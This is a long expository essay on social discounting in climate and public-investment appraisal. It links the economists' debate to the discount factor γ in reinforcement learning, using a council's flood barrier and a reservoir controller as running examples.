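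Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, is less willing to give up discounting. In *Climate Ethics* (2017), he argues that the standard objections to time preference are weaker than philosophers suppose, and that a rate of zero, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications. One of his worries is that if saving for another year always makes more consumption possible later, a planner who never discounts may postpone that consumption forever.

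Discounting doesn't reliably prevent endless postponement here either. If the feast grows by 2% a year and welfare is proportional to its size, a planner with δ at 1% also waits for ever. It works better to assume that extra consumption adds less welfare the more people already consume. In Ramsey's model, a planner with δ at zero and η at 2 still lets people consume half of their income every year, though that is austere.

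### Infinite futures

There is also a mathematical argument against equal treatment, developed by the economists Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965. They studied rankings of infinite streams of welfare. They assumed that a ranking can compare any two streams, that a stream is better if welfare rises at some dates and falls at none, and that tiny changes to a stream never make its place in the ranking jump, a condition called continuity. Such a ranking must give some priority to earlier welfare, which economists call impatience, so it cannot treat all dates alike.

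A simplified version shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a stream has one unit of welfare at a single date and none at any other. If all dates count equally, moving the unit from year 1 to year 2, or to year 1,000,000, doesn't change how good the stream is. But the later the unit comes, the longer the stream matches one with no welfare. Under a strong form of continuity, the ranking must then treat the two streams as equally good. That makes a unit in year 1 worthless too, which contradicts the assumption that a gain at one date with no loss at any other is an improvement.

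Arrow considered Koopmans's result a crushing answer to the case for equality. But Koopmans himself stated "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations, and his 1960 paper began as a study of consumers. The result also doesn't determine the size of δ, since a rate of 0.0001% a year satisfies the conditions as well as 1% does. A planner could instead accept that some infinite streams can't be compared, or consider only futures that end. The second option requires only a small yearly chance of extinction, which is a probability rather than a preference for the present.

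The theorem is weak evidence that people matter less in the future. Engineers set the discount factor γ below 1 to avoid the same difficulty with the reservoir system, and nobody would take this as evidence that water matters less next year.

### Favouring nearer generations

Most people think parents may put their own children first, so perhaps the present generation may favour its children over its grandchildren, and its grandchildren over more distant descendants. Stern thought this was the only ethical argument for a positive δ with any force. Mogensen notes that a man who cares more about his wife than about strangers need not think strangers have a lower moral status. In the same way, someone can give nearer generations more weight without holding that later ones matter less in themselves.

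Parfit allowed that kinship might support some discounting, but he thought the discount should level off because we have no reason to favour the fifth generation over the sixth. He also held that special relationships make no difference when we inflict severe harm. Mogensen rejects that last claim. Many people think diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one is permissible, but far harder to justify if the one is their own child.

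Mogensen accepts that the discount must level off and uses this to limit δ. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a constant 1.5% a year, one person now counts for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Anyone who justifies that weight by kinship must also favour one of their own kin over 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive. He suggests that the weight on later welfare should never fall below 1/500. With a constant δ of 1.5%, it falls below that level after about 417 years, and with a δ of 1%, after about 625.

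A single discount rate for a whole society is hard to justify by kinship. Climate change will do most of its harm in poor countries, whose present and future inhabitants are all strangers to many people in rich countries. Kinship gives those people no reason to prefer helping the present inhabitants over the future ones.

Mogensen responds by treating everyone now alive as one group. He imagines two mothers who don't know each other and who, acting together, can save only two of three drowning people: one mother's son, the other's daughter, and a stranger to both. Neither mother has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Humanity might likewise have a joint reason to favour the next generation, which consists of its children, over later generations.

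Mogensen leaves open how personal reasons become joint ones, since a group is not anybody's parent. The 1/500 floor also still applies to joint reasons. Humanity has no living strangers to compare its descendants with, but Mogensen thinks this is morally accidental, because we might have discovered human beings on another planet. With this floor, people today could still have to make great sacrifices if the future population were large enough, so partiality does not give them the protection that Arrow wanted from δ.

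Arrow suggested something close to partiality, in which each generation gives extra weight to its own welfare and treats all later generations alike. As support, he cited a 1994 survey in which respondents gave benefits 100 years away only slightly more weight than benefits 200 years away. But a generation controls only what it hands to its successor, which will favour itself in turn. Arrow argued that saving therefore follows much the same path as it would if everybody discounted at a steady rate, although nobody does. This may explain why societies behave as if δ were positive, but it gives an adviser no reason to give the sixth generation's welfare less weight than the fifth's.

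### What delegation changes

Unlike a citizen, who may favour her own children, a system acting for everyone has none to favour. None of the writers above considers such a system, so applying their arguments to one takes some inference.

By default, an agent should show at most the partiality that morality requires of its principal, not all that morality permits. Mogensen suspects that morality permits much more partiality than it requires. For example, parents may buy their child an expensive present when the money could have helped children in extreme poverty, but they may also buy a cheap one and give away the difference. Because a principal may decide not to use such a permission, an agent should not use it on the principal's behalf without instructions.

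Even with instructions, the result would differ from an ordinary discount rate. Suppose the council tells its system to count residents' children five times as heavily as strangers, and to let the extra weight on their descendants fade away over 150 years. This amounts to a δ of about 1.1% a year for 150 years and zero afterwards, but only for residents' descendants. People elsewhere would have the same lower weight at every date.

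Arrow's concern about excessive sacrifice holds up better when decisions are delegated, since the people who make the sacrifice may limit how much an agent imposes on them. But a budget is the natural way to set that limit. The council can authorise £10 million for flood protection and ask the system to do as much good as possible with it, regardless of when the benefits occur.

Heath also makes an argument about institutions. States look after their own territory first, even if distance has no moral importance in itself, because they know local needs better and can meet them more cheaply. Similarly, each generation might take charge of its own affairs and those of its immediate successors. This arrangement makes sense for a system that schedules road repairs, because it can leave repairs needed in 2150 to whoever is responsible for the roads then.

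Discounting later welfare at a rate δ works badly for lasting harm. A state's duty not to flood its neighbours does not weaken with distance, and later officials may be unable to reverse what earlier ones have done. A proper appraisal already includes uncertainty about distant effects and the cost of influencing them, so using δ to represent either would count it twice.

### Impatient voters

The argument from democracy is about delegation, since a government acts on behalf of its voters. If most voters care less about the distant future than about the present, a government that overrules them looks paternalistic. Arrow and Mordecai Kurz argued along these lines in 1970, long before Weitzman criticized Stern on similar grounds.

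Parfit replied that the argument is about who should decide, not which decision is right. Even if a government must follow the majority, voters still have to work out whether discounting later welfare is justified, and they can't settle that by observing that most of them already do it.

Private impatience is also a poor guide to what people want from government, because many people regret their own impatience and would not want officials to copy it. By contrast, Arrow notes that the rules for nuclear waste require the chance of a rupture over ten thousand years to be very small, which implies almost no discounting.

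Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that anyone who thinks morality consists in satisfying preferences has a reason to respect a person's wish to have good things sooner in their own life. This reason doesn't apply between generations, because the people who would wait are not the people who would benefit. A pension scheme may therefore take its members' impatience into account, whereas the council's barrier mostly benefits residents who have no say. Broome objected that leaving such choices to the preferences of present people disenfranchises future ones.

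In *Representing future generations*, Thompson describes a democratic bias towards the present and argues that living citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process for those who come later, as well as expressing their own preferences. On this view, a public agent can serve future people without claiming a mandate to govern for them. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, similarly find the conflict between democracy and concern for the distant future less obvious than it first appears.

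These arguments suggest that an AI system should follow the council's choice of δ but also show in its advice what happens if future people's welfare counts equally, although none of these writers draws that conclusion. If the council has lawfully set δ at 1.5%, the system should use it. With Stern's growth and η, the barrier then produces a loss of about £0.5 million, compared with a gain of about £13 million if δ is zero. If the system substituted zero on its own initiative, it would take the decision away from the council. But if it reported only the loss, councillors would not know that the barrier fails because they count later residents' welfare for less.

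## Uncertain growth, catastrophe and rates that fall with distance

After the council chooses δ, it still doesn't know how rich its residents will be in 60 years, or whether it will still have residents. Both uncertainties change the discount rate, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Catastrophe as a discount rate

Suppose that every year there is a small probability h, the hazard rate, of a catastrophe that ends a project's benefits for good. The probability that the benefits are still flowing after t years is e^(−ht). If a year of benefits adds U to welfare, its expected value today is

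e^(−ht) × e^(−δt) × U = e^(−(δ + h)t) × U

A constant hazard rate therefore has the same effect as an addition to δ, although it expresses no impatience. Brody and Hughston (2013), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, compare it to credit risk, since even a patient lender charges more interest when they fear default. Brody and Hughston would include the risk in the project's expected payoff and leave the discount rate alone. Either method works, but using both counts the catastrophe twice.

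Stern's 0.1% was a hazard rate of this kind, and it implies a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's survey accepted the reasoning but thought the number looked "pulled out of thin air".

The British Treasury's discount rate has included 1% for catastrophic risk since 2003. If this were an annual chance of extinction, the probability of extinction within a century would be 63%. Freeman and Groom trace the figure to four studies, three of which used the death rates of individuals, including one that used the 1975 British average of 1.18%. Individual mortality is a poor guide to how long a public benefit will last, because a flood barrier keeps its value when one resident dies and another moves in. The 1% has also covered projects becoming obsolete and a small allowance for economic risk, and Freeman and Groom recommend separating these components.

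### Averaging discount factors

Now suppose the council thinks the right rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. Preventing a £50 million loss in 60 years is worth £27.5 million at 1% and £0.9 million at 7%. The average is £14.2 million, which is more than the barrier costs. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would instead give a value of £4.8 million, less than half the barrier's cost.

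Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that the second method is correct, because the analyst should average discount factors instead of rates. If scenario j has probability p_j and a constant rate r_j, the average factor for year t is

A(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

The rate at which A(t) falls is a weighted average of the rates in the scenarios, and the weight on scenario j is

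w_j(t) = p_j e^(−r_j t) / A(t)

Compounding shrinks the weight on every scenario except the one with the lowest rate. In the council's case, the 1% scenario has half the weight at the start, about 64% after 10 years and 99.7% after 100. The table gives the constant yearly rate that produces the same present value as the averaged discount factors.

| Years until the benefit | Average discount factor | Equivalent constant rate |
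|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.437 | 2.8% |
| 60 | 0.284 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 1.07% |

Weitzman proved that the discount rate eventually falls to the lowest value thought possible. He also proved that if each scenario has a constant rate, the speed of the decline equals the weighted variance of those rates, so the rate falls faster when uncertainty is wider. The decline happens because high-rate scenarios contribute almost nothing to the value of distant benefits, not because anyone becomes more patient about the distant future.

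The result depends on the uncertainty persisting. If a new rate were drawn at random every year, high and low draws would largely cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay flat. Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, therefore examined two centuries of American interest rates, and their estimates later became the basis of Britain's declining schedule. Weitzman's formula also assumes that the project is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff is unrelated to which scenario occurs.

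Averaging can give extreme results when a possible rate is close to zero. Discounted at rate δ, a loss of one unit of welfare a year forever has a present value of 1/δ. If δ is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 2%, the average of 1/δ is infinite. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman found that even an infinitesimal probability of a δ near zero produced a similar result for climate damage. An AI system that averages over every ethical view it has read about could therefore end up with the most patient view determining all its choices.

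### Present values or future values

The economist Christian Gollier reversed Weitzman's reasoning. The council could calculate what its £10 million would be worth if invested elsewhere until the flood, instead of discounting the barrier's benefit to the present. In 60 years the money grows to £18 million at 1% and £579 million at 7%. The average is £299 million, far more than the £50 million loss, so the council should invest the money instead of building the barrier. On this method the equivalent rate rises with time, from 4.4% over 10 years to 6.3% over 100, and approaches the highest possible rate.

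Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both methods average pounds across scenarios as if a pound were worth the same in each. In a world where capital earns 7% for 60 years, people become very rich and an extra pound does little for them, so most of the £579 million adds little to welfare.

Their model assumes that people learn the true return, r, just after the project decision and then plan their consumption as well as they can. In each scenario, they are therefore indifferent between an extra pound today and the e^(rt) pounds it would become by year t. The analyst can therefore convert all amounts into either today's pounds or year-t pounds, and both methods give the same rate if the averages are weighted by marginal utility. That rate declines towards the lowest possible rate as t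 increases, as Weitzman had said.

If η is 1 in the council's example, the £18 million in the low-return scenario gets a weight of about 97% and the £579 million gets 3%. The weighted average is £35 million, less than the £50 million that the barrier saves. Weitzman's original formula is exactly right in this case, because people consume the same amount today whether they learn that returns will be high or low. If η is above 1, they consume more today when they learn that returns will be high, which makes a present pound worth less in that scenario and lowers the discount rate further.

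### The precautionary term

Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate even when interest rates are certain. Suppose η is 1 and people in 2086 are equally likely to consume half as much as today or one and a half times as much. Average consumption is the same as today's, but an extra pound is worth twice as much as it is today in the poor case and two thirds as much in the rich one. On average it is worth a third more than a pound today, so the council should save more against the bad outcome.

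If yearly growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and one year's growth says nothing about the next, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

The last term, the precautionary term, is tiny for ordinary fluctuations. In British data for 1948 to 2024, Freeman and Groom find a standard deviation of 2.8% for growth. Even with η at 2, the term lowers the rate by only 0.16 percentage points.

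The term matters much more if low growth can last. Freeman and Groom tested several models on British consumption since 1831. Models in which booms and slumps are temporary gave almost the same rate for every horizon. In one of the models where the economy might settle permanently into low growth, the rate fell from 2.6% for a benefit one year away to 1.3% for one 300 years away. Past data can't establish which kind of model is right, because a single history contains few permanent changes. The speed of the decline therefore depends heavily on judgement, and Freeman and Groom think the rates in Britain's present schedule fall too quickly.

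An expected slowdown in growth is a simpler reason for a lower long-term rate. The median survey respondent forecast growth of 1.35% a year over the next decade but 1% a year over the next century. With η at 1, this difference lowers the discount rate for distant benefits by about a third of a percentage point. Some respondents wanted δ itself to fall with distance in time, but this can lead later governments to abandon the original plan.

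### Projects that pay off in disasters

The risk of a disaster that people survive lowers the discount rate, while the risk of extinction raises it. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of an event that permanently halves consumption. With η at 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much after the event, so the risk lowers the rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the same event killed everyone, the risk would raise the rate by 0.5 points. An adviser who enters "catastrophe, 0.5% a year" without specifying which kind could get the rate wrong by two points.

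Rare disasters are hard to measure. Between 1831 and 2025, British consumption per person fell by more than 5% in only five years: 1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020. With η at 1.25, Freeman and Groom estimate that risks of this size lower the discount rate for a safe benefit by about 0.75 percentage points. A harsher assumption based on international experience, a 1.7% yearly chance of losing 29% of consumption, lowers it by 1.6 points.

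The discount rate for a project also depends on whether it pays off in good times or bad. Freeman and Groom compare two projects that each bring £100 million in ten years if all goes well, with a 2% chance of economic collapse in the meantime. The rate for a safe benefit is 2.26%. One project would lose £200 million in a collapse, which raises its rate to 3.01%. The other would bring £500 million in a collapse, when people need it most, which lowers its rate to 1.65%. Freeman and Groom suggest that pandemic prevention and some defence spending resemble the second project, and that a uniform allowance for risk unfairly penalises them.

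A low rate is appropriate for the council's barrier if the worst floods come in a future where climate change has made people poor, because the barrier then acts as insurance, but a higher rate is appropriate if it mainly protects waterfront property whose value rises and falls with the economy. An AI system preparing the appraisal needs to find out which case is more likely before it applies a standard rate.

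### Growth and extinction risk from AI

AI could change both growth and the chance of catastrophe. If it raised consumption growth to 10% a year, the simple Ramsey rule with Stern's δ and η would give a discount rate of 10.1%, or 20.1% with η at 2. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, the same wealth effect should raise real market interest rates. A risk that AI kills everyone also raises the discount rate, because it adds to the hazard.

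Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning to infer the market's beliefs about AI. People who expect either a boom or extinction have less reason to save, so lenders can demand more interest. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Interest rates alone cannot show which is true, so a planner who takes the growth forecast from bond yields may copy the market's mistake.

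Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. For instance, if AI mainly brings new medical treatments, people might save more to afford them, and rates could stay low. Rates could also rise for reasons a public planner should ignore. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth because it will determine their share of the gains from AI, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. One household's gain from this competition is largely another's loss, so these rates don't measure how much society should discount the future.

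Official forecasts still assume ordinary growth. The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a defining influence on the next 40 years but projects that income per person will be 55% higher by 2065–66, growth of about 1.1% a year.

A planner unsure whether to believe such forecasts or expect a boom should again average discount factors. Suppose the council thinks growth of 10% and growth of 1% are equally likely, and uses Stern's δ and η. The barrier's benefit is worth £26 million today if growth is slow and about £0.1 million if it is fast. The average is £13 million, half its value under slow growth, so the barrier is still worth building. The equivalent discount rate is about 2.3%. Using the average growth rate of 5.5% would instead give a value of £1.7 million.

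A constant yearly hazard can also misstate extinction risk from AI. If AI poses a 10% chance of extinction over the next 20 years and none afterward, the risk lowers the value of anything due in 60 years by 10%. Converting that risk to a yearly hazard of 0.53% and applying it for all 60 years lowers the value by 27%.

### The claim that AI drives the rate to zero

Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will push the social discount rate to about zero by 2040. Ayoki's formula subtracts a new term from the Ramsey rule:

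r = δ + ηg − Ω

Here Ω is the value of finishing long-term public projects sooner with AI. Ayoki calibrates it from estimates of AI's effect on costs and building times, and finds that by 2040 it equals δ + ηg. The rate is then 0.07%. If AI spreads more slowly, Ω stays smaller and the rate settles at 1.1%.

The result comes from the subtraction, which is hard to justify. If AI lets the council finish its barrier five years earlier, the barrier prevents five more years of flooding. The council can count that as a larger benefit and discount it at the ordinary rate. Finishing the barrier early is no reason to lower the rate for projects that AI doesn't speed up.

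Ayoki also argues that δ should be zero and that ηg will converge to zero because growth will remain bounded. But bounded growth can still be positive, and if consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5, the rate is 3% even with δ at zero. Ayoki expects AI to remove most existential risk, but by the paper's own figure of 0.1% a year, that would lower the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing the risk of disasters that people survive would raise the rate.

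A better argument for the claim is that AI may make manufactured goods and services abundant without creating more coastline or a more stable climate, which would make these more valuable relative to everything else. If the discount rate on money is 10% and the value of an unspoiled beach rises by 8% a year, the beach's benefits lose only about 2% of their present value per year of delay. Freeman and Groom recommend raising the price of scarce goods in the appraisal rather than lowering the discount rate, which would also favour projects such as car parks.

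Ayoki proposes testing the theory against yields on 50-year inflation-linked bonds, which should fall towards zero along with the model's rate. Chow and colleagues expect long-term real rates to rise as people come to believe in transformative AI, so the same yields could be evidence against one of the two theories.

### Choices too large for a single rate

A discount rate values small changes to a future whose growth and risks the analyst takes as given. It becomes unreliable when the project changes them. Freeman and Groom illustrate this with people who consume £25,000 a year today and will consume about £30,500 in ten years. With δ at 0.5% and η at 2, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 4.5%. A project that pays each person £10,000 in ten years would then seem worth up to £6,400 per person today. But giving up £6,400 would hurt badly now, and the £10,000 would go to people whom the project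 had made richer. Calculating welfare directly shows that the project is worth only about £4,000 per person, which corresponds to a discount rate of 9.1%.

In this example, the error stays below 10% as long as the benefit is less than 5.6% of future consumption. Few public projects have benefits larger than that, and even a national railway normally would not. Decisions about advanced AI might, because they could change the growth of the whole economy or the survival of everyone in it. The analyst then has no single g or h to put into the formula, since both depend on the decision.

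The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In a simplified version of his problem, AI would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year for ever, but with probability p it would kill everyone at the start. A planner should accept this gamble if (1 − p) times total welfare with fast growth exceeds total welfare with slow growth. We also assume that a year of life at today's living standard is worth six times a year's consumption. The table gives the highest p the planner would accept.

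| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 28% | 0.2% |
| δ = 1.5% | 8% | 1.4% |

With η at 1, extra growth keeps adding welfare without limit, so a patient planner accepts more risk of extinction than an impatient one. The patient planner accepts less risk than the impatient one when η is 2, because extra wealth soon adds little welfare. Knowing that an AI system gives the future great weight is therefore not enough to predict whether it would recommend risking extinction for faster growth.

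*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which analyses the same trade-off in more detail, also finds that its results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Like the Ramsey rule, its model uses a single number, η, for both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption over time, so it cannot separate their effects. The paper concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe, even with η at 1.

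## What the discount factor does inside a learning system

An engineer choosing γ wants training to finish and the resulting policy to work well, and a γ below 1 helps with both. The engineer rarely considers growth forecasts, extinction risk or the claims of later generations.

### Why engineers set γ below 1

One reason, as with the reservoir, is to keep total reward finite when a task has no last day. Another is the way these systems calculate. Many of them keep an estimate V(s) of the total discounted reward that will follow from each state s, and improve it with a rule called the Bellman update:

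new V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of [immediate reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

The estimate for each state relies on estimates for later states, which may be wrong. Multiplying those estimates by γ shrinks their errors. As Rawat explains, David Blackwell proved in 1965 that each full round of updates cuts the largest error to at most γ times its former size. With γ at 0.99, about 690 rounds are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth of its original size. With the daily factor that matches 3% a year, guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 85,000 rounds. With γ at 1, Blackwell's result no longer guarantees that the error will shrink.

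Scarce data is another reason. A system usually learns how its environment behaves from limited records, and if it plans far ahead, it can base its plan on chance patterns in them. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the task and determines how good a policy is. The guidance factor is the one the system plans with, and engineers may set it lower. Jiang and colleagues proved that a higher guidance factor enlarges the set of policies that could be optimal. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, barring ties, but at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best by chance.

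They tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, judging every policy with an evaluation factor of 0.99. The system planned from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best guidance factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. The system did best by planning two or three steps ahead, although the problems had an effective horizon of 100 steps.

In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) explained why this helps in temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next one. Lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ has the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large estimates, apart from a change of scale in the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty is the square of the estimate multiplied by (γₑ − γ)/2γ, which is 0.05 if the factor falls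 from 0.99 to 0.9. It pulls estimates towards zero, so noise in the data moves them less. In experiments on small grids, lowering the factor helped most when data were scarce, but a standard penalty on the model's parameters, without lowering γₑ, did about as well. So, at least in small problems, an engineer can get the statistical benefit without shortening the horizon.

*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) notes that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting in a system that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. A reservoir controller with daily steps and γ at 0.99 therefore plans as if it had a 1% chance of shutting down for good each day. This shutdown probability resembles the hazard rate in a social discount rate, except that nobody has estimated it.

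These reasons depend on the algorithm, the data and the computing budget, not on a judgement about future people. If the council buys a faster computer or collects ten more years of records, its engineers may be able to raise γ even though nobody has changed their mind about what later residents are owed.

### One choice under different discount factors

Suppose a system acts once a year and has to choose between two options. Option A pays 1 every year, starting now. Option B pays nothing for 20 years and then 3 every year. Their discounted totals are

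A = 1 / (1 − γ)  and  B = 3γ²⁰ / (1 − γ)

B is better if 3γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to exceed about 0.947, or a discount rate below about 5.6% a year. Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule, to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, leads to the same figure because a payment that triples in 20 years grows by 5.6% a year.

B is worth 2.3 times as much as A at Stern's 1.4% discount rate and 1.03 times as much at Nordhaus's 5.5%, so a system using either rate would choose B. If the system acts daily and the payments arrive in daily instalments, it will choose B only if 3γ⁷³⁰⁰ > 1, which requires γ to exceed 0.99985.

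| Length of a step | γ | Implied annual rate | Value of B divided by value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.99 | 1.0% | 2.5 | B |
| One year | 0.95 | 5.3% | 1.08 | B |
| One year | 0.90 | 11.1% | 0.36 | A |
| One day | 0.9999 | 3.7% | 1.4 | B |
| One day | 0.9998 | 7.6% | 0.70 | A |
| One day | 0.99 | about 3,800% | about 4 × 10⁻³² | A |

With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 2.6% of its weight after one year. A reward 20 years away would have to be about 7 × 10³¹ times as large as an immediate one to outweigh it, so outcomes that distant have practically no effect on the system's choices.

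Engineers often write γ to two or three decimal places, which is too coarse for a system that acts every day. Annual rates from 1% to 7%, which cover most of the dispute among economists, correspond to daily factors between 0.99997 and 0.99981. A 3% annual rate corresponds to a daily γ of 0.99992. Rounding this to 0.9999 raises the annual rate to 3.7% and lowers the present value of the council's £50 million loss in 60 years from £8.5 million to £5.6 million. Pitis (2019) similarly warns in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, endless income by more than 10%.

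### Blackwell optimality and average reward

In the yearly version of the example, the same policy is optimal for every γ above 0.947. A policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates his result that any problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. In these problems, the values of γ between 0 and 1 also divide into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The example has two segments, which meet at 0.947. A small error in γ doesn't change the decision in the middle of a segment but can reverse it near a boundary, and Nordhaus's rate falls near this one.

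The last boundary is hard to locate in a real problem because it depends on how long actions take to have effects. If B's payments started after 200 years instead of 20, the boundary would be at 0.9945. Mathematicians are still improving the general bounds. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) expresses the boundary as an interest rate and extends the analysis to two-player games. If a bound holds for every decision problem created by fixing one player's strategy, it also holds for the whole game.

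Using a Blackwell-optimal policy amounts to choosing a discount rate extremely close to zero, even though it may seem to avoid the choice. The policy would pick B even if the payments started after 1,000 years, although that choice is right only at discount rates below 0.11%. Anyone who shares Arrow's worry about how much the living would have to sacrifice has reason to object.

Another approach drops γ and maximises average reward, the long-run reward per step. Option A averages 1 a year and Option B averages 3, because a 20-year wait doesn't affect an average over an endless future. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this objective as a natural fit for continuing tasks and long-running control systems. The reservoir's daily releases are a good example because the same situations keep recurring.

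The council's flood barrier costs £10 million once and prevents one loss of £50 million. Averaged over an endless future, both sums shrink to zero, so building the barrier and not building it have the same average reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy would build it. A disaster that killed thousands of people would also leave the average unchanged, as long as the reward eventually returned to its old level. Average reward is therefore a poor objective for one-off public decisions, even for a planner who thinks welfare should count equally at every date.

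### The argument that discounted learning has no proper goal

Some researchers object to γ on logical grounds. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) considers continuing tasks, in which the system acts over one unbroken lifetime instead of starting again after each attempt. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy exists if the system can store a separate decision for each state.

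A large system can't do that. It uses function approximation, a formula or neural network with a limited number of parameters, which can't represent most policies. Suppose it can represent only two policies for the reservoir, one that does better when the water is high and one that does better when it is low. The definition ranks one policy above another only if it does at least as well in every state, so it ranks neither above the other. Naik and colleagues conclude that "best representable policy" has no meaning here, and that discounted learning therefore isn't an optimisation problem.

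The obvious repair is to average a policy's discounted value over the states, which gives each policy a single score. The result depends on the weights. One natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends in it. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, derive what happens then. Let J be the average discounted value and r̄ the average reward per step. Discounted value equals the current reward plus γ times the value from the next step onwards. The mix of states is the same at the next step as at this one, so

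J = r̄ + γJ, and therefore J = r̄ / (1 − γ)

Changing the discount factor γ multiplies every policy's score J by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Maximising J is therefore equivalent to maximising average reward. Standard algorithms, however, take the action with the highest estimated discounted value in each state instead of maximising J, and this choice changes with γ.

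In theory, raising γ towards 1 would also lead to maximising average reward. Naik and colleagues point out that in practice most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1, and nobody knows beforehand how high γ has to be. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

Several later works support this view. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting a "crutch" for researchers whose real goal is good long-term average performance. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues trained systems to satisfy formal rules about behaviour that never ends. They found that average-reward learning was more effective in continuing tasks than rival methods that discount.

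Dropping γ makes convergence harder to prove, though. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the average-reward version of the Bellman update no longer shrinks errors at every round, however one measures them, and that convergence proofs require more conditions. Researchers often use discounting to get around this. According to *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026), many earlier analyses of average-reward problems build on techniques for discounted problems, which approach the average-reward case as γ tends to 1.

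Kazemi and colleagues note that average-reward methods which learn by trial and error typically need every state to be reachable from every other state under some policy. They relax this condition a little, but it still matters a great deal for public decisions, because some choices are irreversible. Once a council has demolished its old town centre, for example, a system that learns by trial and error can't discover the long-run average reward of keeping it.

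Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, criticise discounting from a robotics perspective and call it "a kind of mathematical hack". In their example, a robot at position 0 on a line should reach position 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the whole trip costs 15. The robot can also stay at position 0 by pushing against a wall, which costs 1 each time. With a discount factor of γ, pushing for ever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ), which is less than the discounted cost of the trip if γ is below about 0.916. The optimal policy is then never to leave, although the undiscounted cost grows without limit.

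An economist might not call this a failure. If each step lasted a year and the costs were in pounds, a planner with a 10% discount rate would also stay put. Staying costs £1 a year for ever, which has a present value of £11.00, while the trip's costs have a present value of £11.72. The outcome is wrong only if the robot's owner wants a rate other than 10%. Georgiev and colleagues prefer to add up the real costs without discounting and let the task end when the robot reaches its goal. They show that minimising average cost can also fail, because a robot may circle for ever in a region where each step has a low cost. Their method suits projects that end, such as building a barrier, better than ongoing ones, such as running a reservoir.

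*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* also rejects scoring each policy by its discounted value from the system's starting state. This score ranks policies clearly, but Naik and colleagues think it gives too much weight to the early part of the system's life. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defends the same score as arguably the more natural one when the aim is to produce a single good policy at the end of training.

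For a public planner, the defence is the stronger position, because discounted value from today's state is present value, and a positive discount rate means giving the early years more weight. Naik and colleagues' argument counts against engineers who use γ as a shortcut to good long-run performance, but not against a council that has decided on 3% and wants the policy with the highest present value. With function approximation, however, the best policy the network can express may change when the starting point is next year's water level, so the council may have reason to retrain the system.

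### Discounts that depend on the situation

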